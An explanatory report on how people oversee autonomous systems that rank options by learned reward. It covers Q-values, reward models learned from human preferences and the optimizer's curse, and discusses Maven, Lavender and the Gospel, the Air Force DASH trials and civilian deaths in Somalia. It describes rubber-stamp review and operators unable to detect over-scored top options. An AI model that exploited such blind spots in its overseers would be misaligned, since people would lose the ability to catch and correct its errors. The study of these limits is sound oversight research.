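# Human oversight of learned reward-based target and action rankings in autonomous systems

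## How a learned system ranks its options and acts on the ranking

Some autonomous systems score every available option, rank the options by score and act on the top one. The score rates the option's likely result, using either a formula that designers wrote or a model that learned from human judgements. Such rankings can determine a robot's next movement, a chatbot's answer or a patient's treatment, and their most consequential use is in military targeting. A human reviewer oversees the system by approving, rejecting or changing what it proposes, or by checking it afterwards. Reviewers are useful only if they can tell a good ranking from a bad one, which is hard when the scores come from a neural network that gives no readable reasons for them. Most of the controlled evidence on how people handle this difficulty comes from simulations, games, medicine and language models, and a finding from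 one of these settings may not hold in another.

### From a situation to an action

Learned systems that rank their options all follow much the same steps. The software takes in a description of the situation, lists the available actions, scores each one, sorts them by score, and either carries out the top action or presents the top few to a person.

A hypothetical search drone flying over a town after an earthquake has four buildings to choose from. Its designers score each building by the number of survivors the drone is expected to find there, minus penalties for flight risk and battery use.

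| Building | Survivors found | Flight risk | Battery use | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| D | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

A ranks highest, so the drone flies to A. An operator who can see the whole table can challenge that ranking, because A leads by one extra survivor and its extra flight risk offsets most of that lead. A system is opaque if the people relying on it cannot read its reasons for a score from its parameters. Such a system would show only the last column, and nobody can tell from 4.5, 4.2, 2.5 and 1.7 that A carries two and a half times the flight risk of B.

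Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, built a system that acts on a learned ranking. Its agent is a language model that operates a computer by clicking and typing. After the agent has done some damage, such as posting a file of employee data in a public channel, a language model writes ten candidate plans for repairing it. A second, much smaller model scores the plans, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. The design includes no step at which a person approves the choice. On 50 test tasks, human judges compared complete runs of this agent with runs of the same agent without the ranking step. From the judges' choices, the researchers estimated that people prefer the agent with the ranking step 67% of the time. A learned ranking can therefore improve what a system does, but it only orders the plans it is given, so if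 all ten are poor, the agent still carries out one of them.

### Reward, return and action value

Reward is a number that says how good an outcome counts as being for the system. The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns from rewards how to act. Actions often pay off late, so the theory adds up rewards over time. The sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

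Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a goal worth 1.0 with γ = 0.99. An agent that reaches it in 15 steps has a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has 0.84.

The discount factor γ can change the ranking even when the reward stays the same. Murphy illustrates this with an agent on the middle square of a three-square corridor, where leaving at one end earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0, only the very next step counts, so stepping towards the reward and stepping away from it both score 0. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the score, and both steps score 1 because the agent can always turn round later. With γ = 0.9, the step towards the reward scores 0.9 and the step away about 0.73. Of the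 three values, only 0.9 ranks one step above the other. Murphy notes that the designer chooses γ, as well as the reward.

The score that the system ranks is the action value, written Q(s,a):

Q(s,a) = the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the system's policy afterwards

The policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions, and "expected" means averaged over the things that might happen, weighted by their probability. A system that always acts on the top of its list follows the greedy rule:

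a* = argmax Q(s,a)

a* is the action with the largest action value in situation s. Murphy points out that choosing a policy this way to maximise expected reward is an instance of the old principle of maximising expected utility.

The definition of Q assumes that the system will keep choosing its own actions. If the drone's score for building A includes the value of a second search nearby, but the operator plans to recall the drone after the first, the score describes a mission that will not take place. The greedy rule always picks the action with the highest score, however small its lead. Murphy compares it with a softer rule, which systems use while they are still learning and which picks actions at random but favours high scores. Given two actions that score 4.90 and 5.10, the softer rule picks the better one 55% of the time; given 1.00 and 9.00, it picks the better one practically always.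 In problems of realistic size, the system works with estimates of Q, and picking the largest of several estimates tends to favour those that are too high.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

The drone's designers wrote their reward down as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. People recognise when these are done well but cannot easily define that in terms of a robot's sensors. The paper's method learns the reward from comparisons instead. A person watches two clips of the software's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the software trains to maximise the predicted reward. The comparisons, the reward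 model's learning and the software's training all run at the same time. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours for a whole task. They judged less than 1% of what the software did.

The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the rewards of two options, then

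P(a person prefers x to y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

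Makers of chatbots use the same method. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), they often replace a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. In its simplest form, that number is a weighted sum of the features the network computes for a question and its answer. A mid-sized model such as LLaMA 7B computes 4,096 of these features. None of them has a label like "flight risk", so the model is more opaque than a system whose display hides labelled columns.

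The formula depends only on the difference r(x) − r(y). If the drone's totals had come from a reward model of this kind, the gap of 0.3 between A and B would mean that a person comparing the two should pick A about 57% of the time, and the gap of 2.8 between A and D would mean about 94%. Adding 100 to all four totals would change none of these predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero because their data did not fix where zero lies. So a total of 4.5 on an operator's screen may belong to a good option or to the least bad of four bad ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore recommends that developers test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute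 amount.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) trace the problem to the question people have to answer. Someone who compares two bad performances can call them equal but cannot call them bad. The researchers instead have a person watch one run of a simulated robot and rate it, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good", which provides more information than a comparison. However, their training method takes one run from each class and checks only that the model puts them in the right order, so here too, adding a constant to every predicted return would not change the fit. They also prove that even error-free ratings are consistent with multiple reward functions, and that no other training objective could narrow this set without further assumptions.

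### Probability, forecast and worth

A number next to an option on a screen can mean at least three things, and people often confuse them.

The score used for ranking can be the probability that an object is of a certain type, such as a 90% chance that building A has people in it. The operator can check this probability against a thermal image and, over many missions, count how often buildings marked 90% had people in them.

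The score a system uses to rank an action can be a forecast of the action's result. For example, a drone may forecast that searching building A will find six survivors. Evidence can test the forecast only after the drone acts, and only for the action it took. If the drone searches A and finds four survivors, the forecast was too high, but nobody learns how many it would have found in building B.

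Or it can be an expected reward, such as the 4.5 for A. This figure contains the forecasts and, on top of them, a judgement of worth. The table counts one unit of flight risk as heavily as one survivor, and somebody had to decide that. Call this weight w and leave the rest alone:

A = 6.0 − 1.0w − 0.5

B = 5.0 − 0.4w − 0.4

With w = 1, A ranks first, as in the table. At w = 1.5 the two buildings tie, and at w = 2 B ranks first by 3.8 to 3.5. Even if the operator has confirmed every forecast in the table, she cannot say whether A should rank first until she knows w and agrees with it, and she cannot work out what w should be from a thermal image. Likewise, in a graver decision, a 95% probability that a vehicle is a military truck does not settle whether anyone should strike it.

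When a system learns its reward from comparisons, it also learns how much weight to give each criterion, and nobody writes those weights down. Li and colleagues, for example, asked 20 annotators to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew up eight criteria for a good plan from these explanations, including speed, thoroughness, avoiding new harm and respecting the user's own choices. They then gathered 1,130 comparisons from people who were shown the criteria, and trained the scoring model on the overall choices. A separate statistical analysis indicated that people preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans even if they were somewhat less thorough, and that they gave more weight to respecting the user's choices in scenarios about mental health support. The scoring model presumably learned such patterns, but it outputs only one number per plan.

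In 130 cases, two annotators judged the same pair of plans. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people value different things in a recovery. That is plausible, but hurried reading or confusing plans would also lower agreement, and the causes can't be separated using this figure alone. Whatever the cause, the model has to turn the conflicting answers into a single ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the effect as a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule nobody chose for trading off one person's preferences against another's.

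### Where a person can step in

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight at design time, at run time and at inspection time. Run-time oversight includes two different tasks, approving an action before it starts and stopping one already under way, so there are four points at which a person can intervene.

Before deployment, people choose the reward, the discount, the actions the system may consider and the comparisons it learns from. A mistake in any of these affects every later ranking, so this is the time to ask whether the drone's w should be 1 or 2.

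With a human in the loop, an operator can look at the ranking and approve or refuse each proposed action before the system takes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warns that operators begin to rubber-stamp proposals when they have too many to review.

During the action, the operator can have a veto, so the drone flies to A unless the operator calls it back. One person can watch more drones this way, but has to notice a problem without being prompted, while there is still time for the drone to turn back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that such a monitor needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

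A reviewer can go through the log after the mission, too late to change that mission but in time to correct many later ones. The log must record what the drone did, and it should also keep the forecasts so that the reviewer can compare the six survivors predicted at A with the number found.

### Meaningful review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to stop a much larger share of wrong proposals than of right ones.

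In a hypothetical case, three reviewers each sign a decision on the same 100 proposals, ten of which are wrong. The first approves everything. The second rejects ten at random, which on average stops one wrong proposal and nine right ones, although the 10% rejection rate matches the system's error rate and would look diligent in a report. The third stops eight of the ten wrong proposals (80%) and four of the 90 right ones (about 4%). Only the third meets the definition, though the records for all three contain 100 signatures. How far apart the two percentages must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

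*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reaches a similar view through its definitions. An approver is one step in producing a decision. An overseer, as the paper defines the term, must be prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A design can include an approver without an overseer, and the paper holds that there is no meaningful oversight when the human does little more than rubber-stamp the output.

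The four ingredients of the definition resemble the conditions that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* lists for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (a reviewer must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Motivation is a useful addition because a reviewer who meets the other conditions may still approve cases without checking them properly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, includes a measurement for each condition it sets. It proposes measuring skill by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds unaided, and time by comparing the median length of a review with the time available.

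The operator of the opaque drone shows how one missing ingredient makes the others ineffective. Suppose she has an hour per decision, long experience and full authority to ground the aircraft, but the system has underestimated the flight risk at building A. The risk should be 2.0, which would lower A's score to 3.5 and put B first. Her screen still shows 4.5, 4.2, 2.5 and 1.7, as it would if the estimate were right. Unless she knows something about building A from another source, she will do the same thing in both cases.

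## Rankings in use and what the reviewer is shown

Militaries disclose little about the scores their targeting software uses, and public sources rarely show whether a fielded targeting tool was trained on reward. Most of the scores that are known, or that can be guessed from how a tool works, are of other kinds, such as a detector's confidence that an object is a truck. Systems with an explicit reward score are easier to find outside the military. In both military and non-military systems, the reviewer usually sees a short list or a marked image, with little of the reasoning that produced it.

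### Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the resulting platform, Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. An analyst who doubts what Maven displays may therefore have fewer other places to look.

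Maven's vision models find objects in the images and classify them. On the screen, a yellow box marks a potential target, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Developers trained these models on millions of labelled images, which taught them to predict what people would call an object. The natural score for such a model is a probability.

Another component, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender, proposes which aircraft or other platform should attack each target, and with which munition. This is a choice among actions, so it is the part of Maven that most resembles the search drone's choice among buildings. Any such tool must balance factors such as a munition's chance of success and how many are left. There is no public information on what the recommender optimises, or on whether its designers specified the trade-offs themselves or had a model learn them from past decisions.

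Detecting a vehicle does not settle whether to attack it, as a 2019 raid illustrates. US special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside, which the detection could not show.

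The public can link Maven to very few individual strikes. Airwars describes one set of strikes on sites in Iraq. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify targets for these strikes, which was the first such public statement about particular strikes. The Department of Defense later admitted one civilian casualty from them.

### How long a check can take

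In March 2026, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, claimed that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware, which relays the claim from The Register, adds that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matches the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people. Putting the two figures together gives an illustrative sum:

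1,000 recommendations ÷ 20 people = 50 per person per hour

3,600 seconds ÷ 50 = 72 seconds per recommendation

The rate of 1,000 recommendations an hour describes what the software can produce, and the figure of 20 staff comes from a separate claim about one unit. Nobody has reported that 20 people share 1,000 recommendations an hour. Staff may discard many recommendations unread and spend much longer on the few that lead to a strike.

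The journalist Katrina Manson, author of a book on Project Maven, gives daily figures instead. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she puts the system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. With 20 people on duty around the clock, 5,000 a day would leave just under six minutes for each target, and 1,000 a day nearly half an hour. The estimated time therefore depends heavily on which claim is used, and none of these results is a measured review time. In 72 seconds, a reviewer might be able to compare a yellow box with the image beneath it, but would not have time to watch a house and see whether a family lives there.

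Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, though he could see little of why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and it does not show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, give better evidence on whether people in his position catch errors.

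The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but much of Maven's speed comes from earlier steps, when analysts find a target and fix its location. A commander who approves a strike depends on those earlier checks, and may not know whether an analyst spent an hour on the target or clicked once. For some intelligence, there may be no earlier check. Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" reports that no human had handled.

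### Lavender and the Gospel

During the Gaza war, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. It searches surveillance data for signs of enemy use and passes each recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to send it on. Aviv Kohavi, who headed the IDF until 2023, said the system produced 100 targets a day in the war of May 2021 and Israel attacked half of them. Before that, analysts had found about 50 a year in Gaza. The share attacked does not show how strictly analysts reviewed the recommendations, because a target can also go unused when no aircraft is free or the war ends.

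The Gospel bases its recommendations on resemblance to earlier cases. A report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the system's training data lacked examples of what was not a target, because analysts had discarded the intelligence they rejected. A model trained without rejected cases has little basis for learning to distinguish targets from non-targets. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since corrected this.

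A second Israeli system, Lavender, lists people. Six intelligence officers described it to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian. According to the officers, Lavender at one point linked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the IDF approved its wide use after a check of a sample found it 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were listed by mistake. The 90% figure appears to measure only whether a man belonged to an armed group. The published accounts do not explain how Lavender identifies these men, and nothing in them suggests that it uses a reward.

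One of the officers said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. At that rate, three dozen checks take 12 minutes, so the number of targets alone does not explain why the checks were so short, unless other work filled the rest of his day. According to the testimony, officers were also under pressure to supply targets. One source who defended the practice said that a junior militant did not justify the manpower, so the military accepted the software's margin of error.

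The IDF disputed these reports. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and that the "system" is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' account of how long checks took and the IDF's account of its rules could both be accurate, but the two sides disagree about what Lavender is. Deciding between them would require records of individual reviews, including how long each lasted and how many targets the analysts refused, and such records are not public.

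Reviewers also received simplified outputs from other software. A senior Israeli military source told The Guardian that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. A colour is quick to read but hides both the estimate and its uncertainty. Somebody also had to choose the number of civilians at which green turns to yellow, which is a value judgement, like choosing the weight w on the search drone's flight risk. Once an analyst accepted a target, a program called Fire Factory could calculate munitions, assign targets to aircraft and propose a schedule. Bloomberg reported before the war that the program cut this work from hours to minutes.

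### The US Air Force's planning trials

The accounts of Maven and Lavender describe how quickly people approve a machine's proposals but seldom how many of those proposals are bad. Two US Air Force trials in Las Vegas in 2025 provide some figures on bad proposals. The trials are part of a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which companies build planning tools and military staff use them in simulated battles. The Air Force ran the trials, judged the results and reported them itself.

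In DASH-2, software tools had to match an aircraft and a weapon to a target. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. Not all of the software's plans were viable. Claude gave the example of plans that chose an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when clouds can blind its sensor. He attributed such errors partly to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks.

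A reviewer could quickly catch the infrared mistake if the screen showed the weapon's guidance type next to the weather. A bare rank or score would give her no reason to look. The speed comparison should also include her review time. If checking a plan properly took two minutes, for example, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human team needed to write its three. The eight seconds needed to produce the plans would be the full time to a decision only if nobody checked them.

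In September 2025, DASH-3 set broader problems, such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one. Neither Henley's account nor a later Breaking Defense interview with Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explains how the judges decided which plans were viable. Both also omit the number of plans, the identity of the judges and whether the judges knew which plans came from software, which matters because judges who expect a tool to do well may score it more generously.

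Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tools handled only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

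The headline comparison is also flawed because it sets the best of several tools against people in general. The average tool may have done much worse, and the best company team may have benefited from luck as well as skill. The trial could not show whether the DASH-2 weather problem had gone away, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

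The 97% figure, even if accurate, would leave the ranking untested because it measures only how many plans could work. A commander who receives ten workable plans also needs to know whether the first is better than the second. Such a high success rate would also make review harder in one respect, because a reviewer would see only one unusable plan in about 33 and could approve a long run of good ones before a bad one appeared. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described a more active review. She called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point for her own planning.

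### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Trials count bad plans, but the harm that matters occurs in the field, and one analysis has tried to look for it there. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's study of alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, the month in which, according to Manson, Maven reached a base used by US special forces there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays these figures from The Intercept's version:

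| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilians killed per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, and most of the increase corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 or so deaths correspond to the rise in deaths per strike.

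These totals are not enough to attribute either part of the increase to Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The looser rules covered only about the last nine months of the "before" period but, unless the government tightened them again, all of the "after" period. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

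Strikes were also rising before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose count is now in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* archive, recorded at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number of the year before. Maven reached Somalia more than ten months into Trump's first year.

One of Maven's aims was to find more targets, which can itself lead to more strikes. The extra strikes may therefore not be due to policy alone, and looking only at deaths per strike could miss part of Maven's influence. Maven could also have made individual strikes more accurate while looser rules hid the improvement. To separate these effects, an analyst would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

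The analysis does support Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. A Palantir spokesperson called the technology critical to "the protection of civilians", but the Somalia totals do not support this. There were also reasons to doubt the early software. Bot Mutiny, again via The Intercept, cites Manson's book for the claim that the first Maven models were less than 30% accurate at detection in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

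### Systems with an explicit reward score

Researchers describe their own systems in far more detail than militaries do. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built software that advises one person supervising six search-and-rescue drones in a simulated town. It generates possible actions, such as dealing with a stuck drone or raising the confidence a drone needs before it reports a possible victim. It predicts the situation each action would lead to and estimates the long-term reward from there. It then sends the operator up to three actions with the highest estimates, leaving out any with a negative estimate. The operator can ignore the advice.

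Finding a victim is rare, so a reward based only on finds would be zero at most moments and would hardly separate one action from another. The researchers therefore trained the model to predict a broader sum:

U = w₀R + w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

R is the return over the rest of the mission. Each ψ (psi) is another measure, such as the area the drones scan, the average time an alert waits or the number of detection errors, and each w is a weight. This makes U a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. They chose the weights by trial and error, training a model on each set and testing whether its advice was good. An operator who receives three suggested actions sees none of this, so she cannot tell whether an action came first because it should find more people or because it should shorten the queue of alerts.

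The researchers produced the training data by altering and re-simulating recorded missions by human operators, which gave them about 1,000 synthetic missions. On missions held back for testing, the better of two models had an average error of 0.55 in estimating U, on a scale from 1 to 22. Barr and colleagues consider this accurate enough to choose good advice, but that depends on how much the actions differ in U. If two differ by only 0.3, as buildings A and B do, a typical error could reverse their order, although errors that shift both estimates the same way would not.

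They also tested part of the ranking directly. For each of eight recorded missions, they simulated versions in which the operator left the detection thresholds alone, raised them or lowered them, and counted the victims found. Leaving the thresholds alone worked best in three missions, and the model never recommended changing them there. Raising them worked best in the other five. The model recommended this in 11% of the situations and otherwise ranked handling a detection alert first. It never recommended lowering them. The model therefore avoided clearly bad recommendations, but the test does not show that its top-ranked action was the best one available in each situation.

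The same screen displays detections that a neural network has scored by confidence. If the confidence passes a high threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator to decide. If it passes only a lower threshold, the drone keeps scanning around the object and the operator gets an alert that expires. The operator can check a detection against the image, but can't check the order of the suggested actions that way.

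The operator may have good grounds to overrule the software, because it cannot interpret the map or the written intelligence messages that arrive during the mission. But she has little time, since a mission lasts 20 minutes and the drones keep sending alerts. In a preliminary version, the software's advice had its own tab, and operators who felt pressed to answer the drones often missed it. The researchers then put the advice and the alerts in one list, with the advice in orange and the alerts in green. They report that participants accepted the advice at a high rate and that performance improved significantly. This is good evidence that the advice was useful, but not that operators would have refused bad advice, since accepting everything would have produced the same improvement.

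The computer-use agent that repairs its own damage acts without any such operator, and Li and colleagues argue that relying on people for these repairs is neither scalable nor practical. They also tested a version guided by eight written criteria instead of the learned reward model. The reward model version scored 45 Elo points higher, so people would prefer its results to those of the criteria version about 56% of the time, compared with 67% against the agent with no ranking step. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came without a learned score, and a reviewer can at least read the written criteria and dispute them.

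Google's data centres used software from the AI laboratory DeepMind to predict how different cooling settings would affect energy use. At first, the software recommended settings that operators could apply or reject. In 2018, the companies announced that it now applied its chosen settings itself, within safety limits, while operators supervised and could take back control. The software's score is close to a forecast of a physical quantity, which operators can compare with meter readings.

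## Why the highest-scored options are often over-scored

Even if the forecasts of Google's cooling software were right on average across all the settings it could choose, the settings it did choose would tend to save less energy than forecast. This is because the software applies whichever setting has the best forecast, and some forecasts are good only because they are wrong. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer’s Curse*. It matters for human oversight because a reviewer normally sees only the options at the top of a ranking, where these errors are concentrated.

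### How selection favours errors

In the simplest case, n options are equally good, and each score is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the top score has the largest of the n errors, which is usually positive and tends to grow with n.

| Equally good options | Average excess of the top score over the true value |
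| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler report the figures for up to ten options, and the same calculation gives those for 100 and 1,000. The figures are proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors in the search drone's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the top-scored of ten equally good buildings would score 0.77 too high on average.

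The result does not depend on the normal distribution. A proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) compares the top-scored option with the truly best one. The top-scored option has a score at least as high and a true value no higher, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero because that option is defined by its true value, not its score, so the top-scored option's error averages zero or more.

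The effect is smaller when the options differ in value. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the truly best option gets the top score 73% of the time, and the top score is 0.54 too high on average. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which they fixed in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007). The inflation therefore fades more slowly as the differences in value grow than readers of the original paper would think.

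Errors that all the options share also weaken the effect. If a faulty camera makes the drone overrate every building by the same amount, choosing the one with the highest score doesn't increase the error.

### What reaches the reviewer

Real options are rarely all equally good. Suppose that the true values of 100 options also follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero and the same variance as the errors, 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the top score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the value to expect behind that score:

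expected true value = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so the option that scores 3.55 is worth about 1.77, and the rest of its score is error.

A developer who tested this scorer on a random sample of the 100 options would find that its errors cancel out. But the reviewer sees only the top option, whose score is too high by 1.77 on average. If the screen shows the top three, their scores average about 3.1 and their true values about 1.6. Good accuracy across the whole list is therefore weak evidence that the scores on the screen are accurate, and only a check on top-ranked options would reveal the over-scoring. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the same problem in randomised experiments, where an organisation tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best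 result.

The ranking is still useful. On average, an option picked at random would be worth zero, the top-scored option is worth 1.77, and the option a perfect scorer would pick is worth 2.51. When every score has the same error variance, the formula shrinks them all by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A reviewer who knows only the scores should still prefer the top option, and would usually do worse by switching to the second because the first looked too good.

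The ranking itself is misleading when some options have noisier scores than others. Suppose smoke hides ten of 100 buildings, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. On average, the highest-scored smoky building would score about 4.9 but have a true value of about 0.5, while the highest-scored of the 90 clear buildings would score about 3.5 and have a true value of about 1.7. The drone would usually fly to a smoky building, and an operator who saw only the scores would think that building was far better than the others.

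### Overestimation inside Q-learning

Selection can inflate scores even before a system ranks anything for a reviewer. Q-learning is a standard method for learning action values from experience. After each action, the software moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here r is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The maximum of the estimates tends to be too high, which inflates the target and raises Q(s,a). That value is then used in the targets for earlier situations, so their estimates are inflated too.

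Thrun and Schwartz analysed this in 1993. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give their result: if the errors lie anywhere between −ε and ε with equal probability and there are m actions, each target is too high by up to

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the excess is 0.54. If every target included that excess as well as the inflation passed back from the next situation, the total would grow towards 0.54 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.4, several times the size of any single error.

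Van Hasselt had proposed a remedy in 2010, the double estimator. The software learns two sets of action values from different experiences. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value:

target = r + γ Q₂(s′, argmax Q₁(s′,a′))

If Q₁ overrates an action by chance, Q₂ probably does not overrate the same one.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari games by Q-learning, and found overestimation in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the game scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. Their modified version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second estimate. It raised the median game score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. Overestimation does not always damage the ranking, since DQN played Pong optimally while overestimating slightly.

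Double DQN evaluates the action a network chooses using an older copy of that network, which tends to repeat the same mistakes. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of action values that share most of one network, which reduced the overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. Two fully separate networks reduced it further, often to the point of underestimation, but improved overall play less (23% over Double DQN, compared with 31%). A system can perform well with inaccurate action values, so an operator cannot infer from good performance that the values on her screen are right.

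### Errors that are not random

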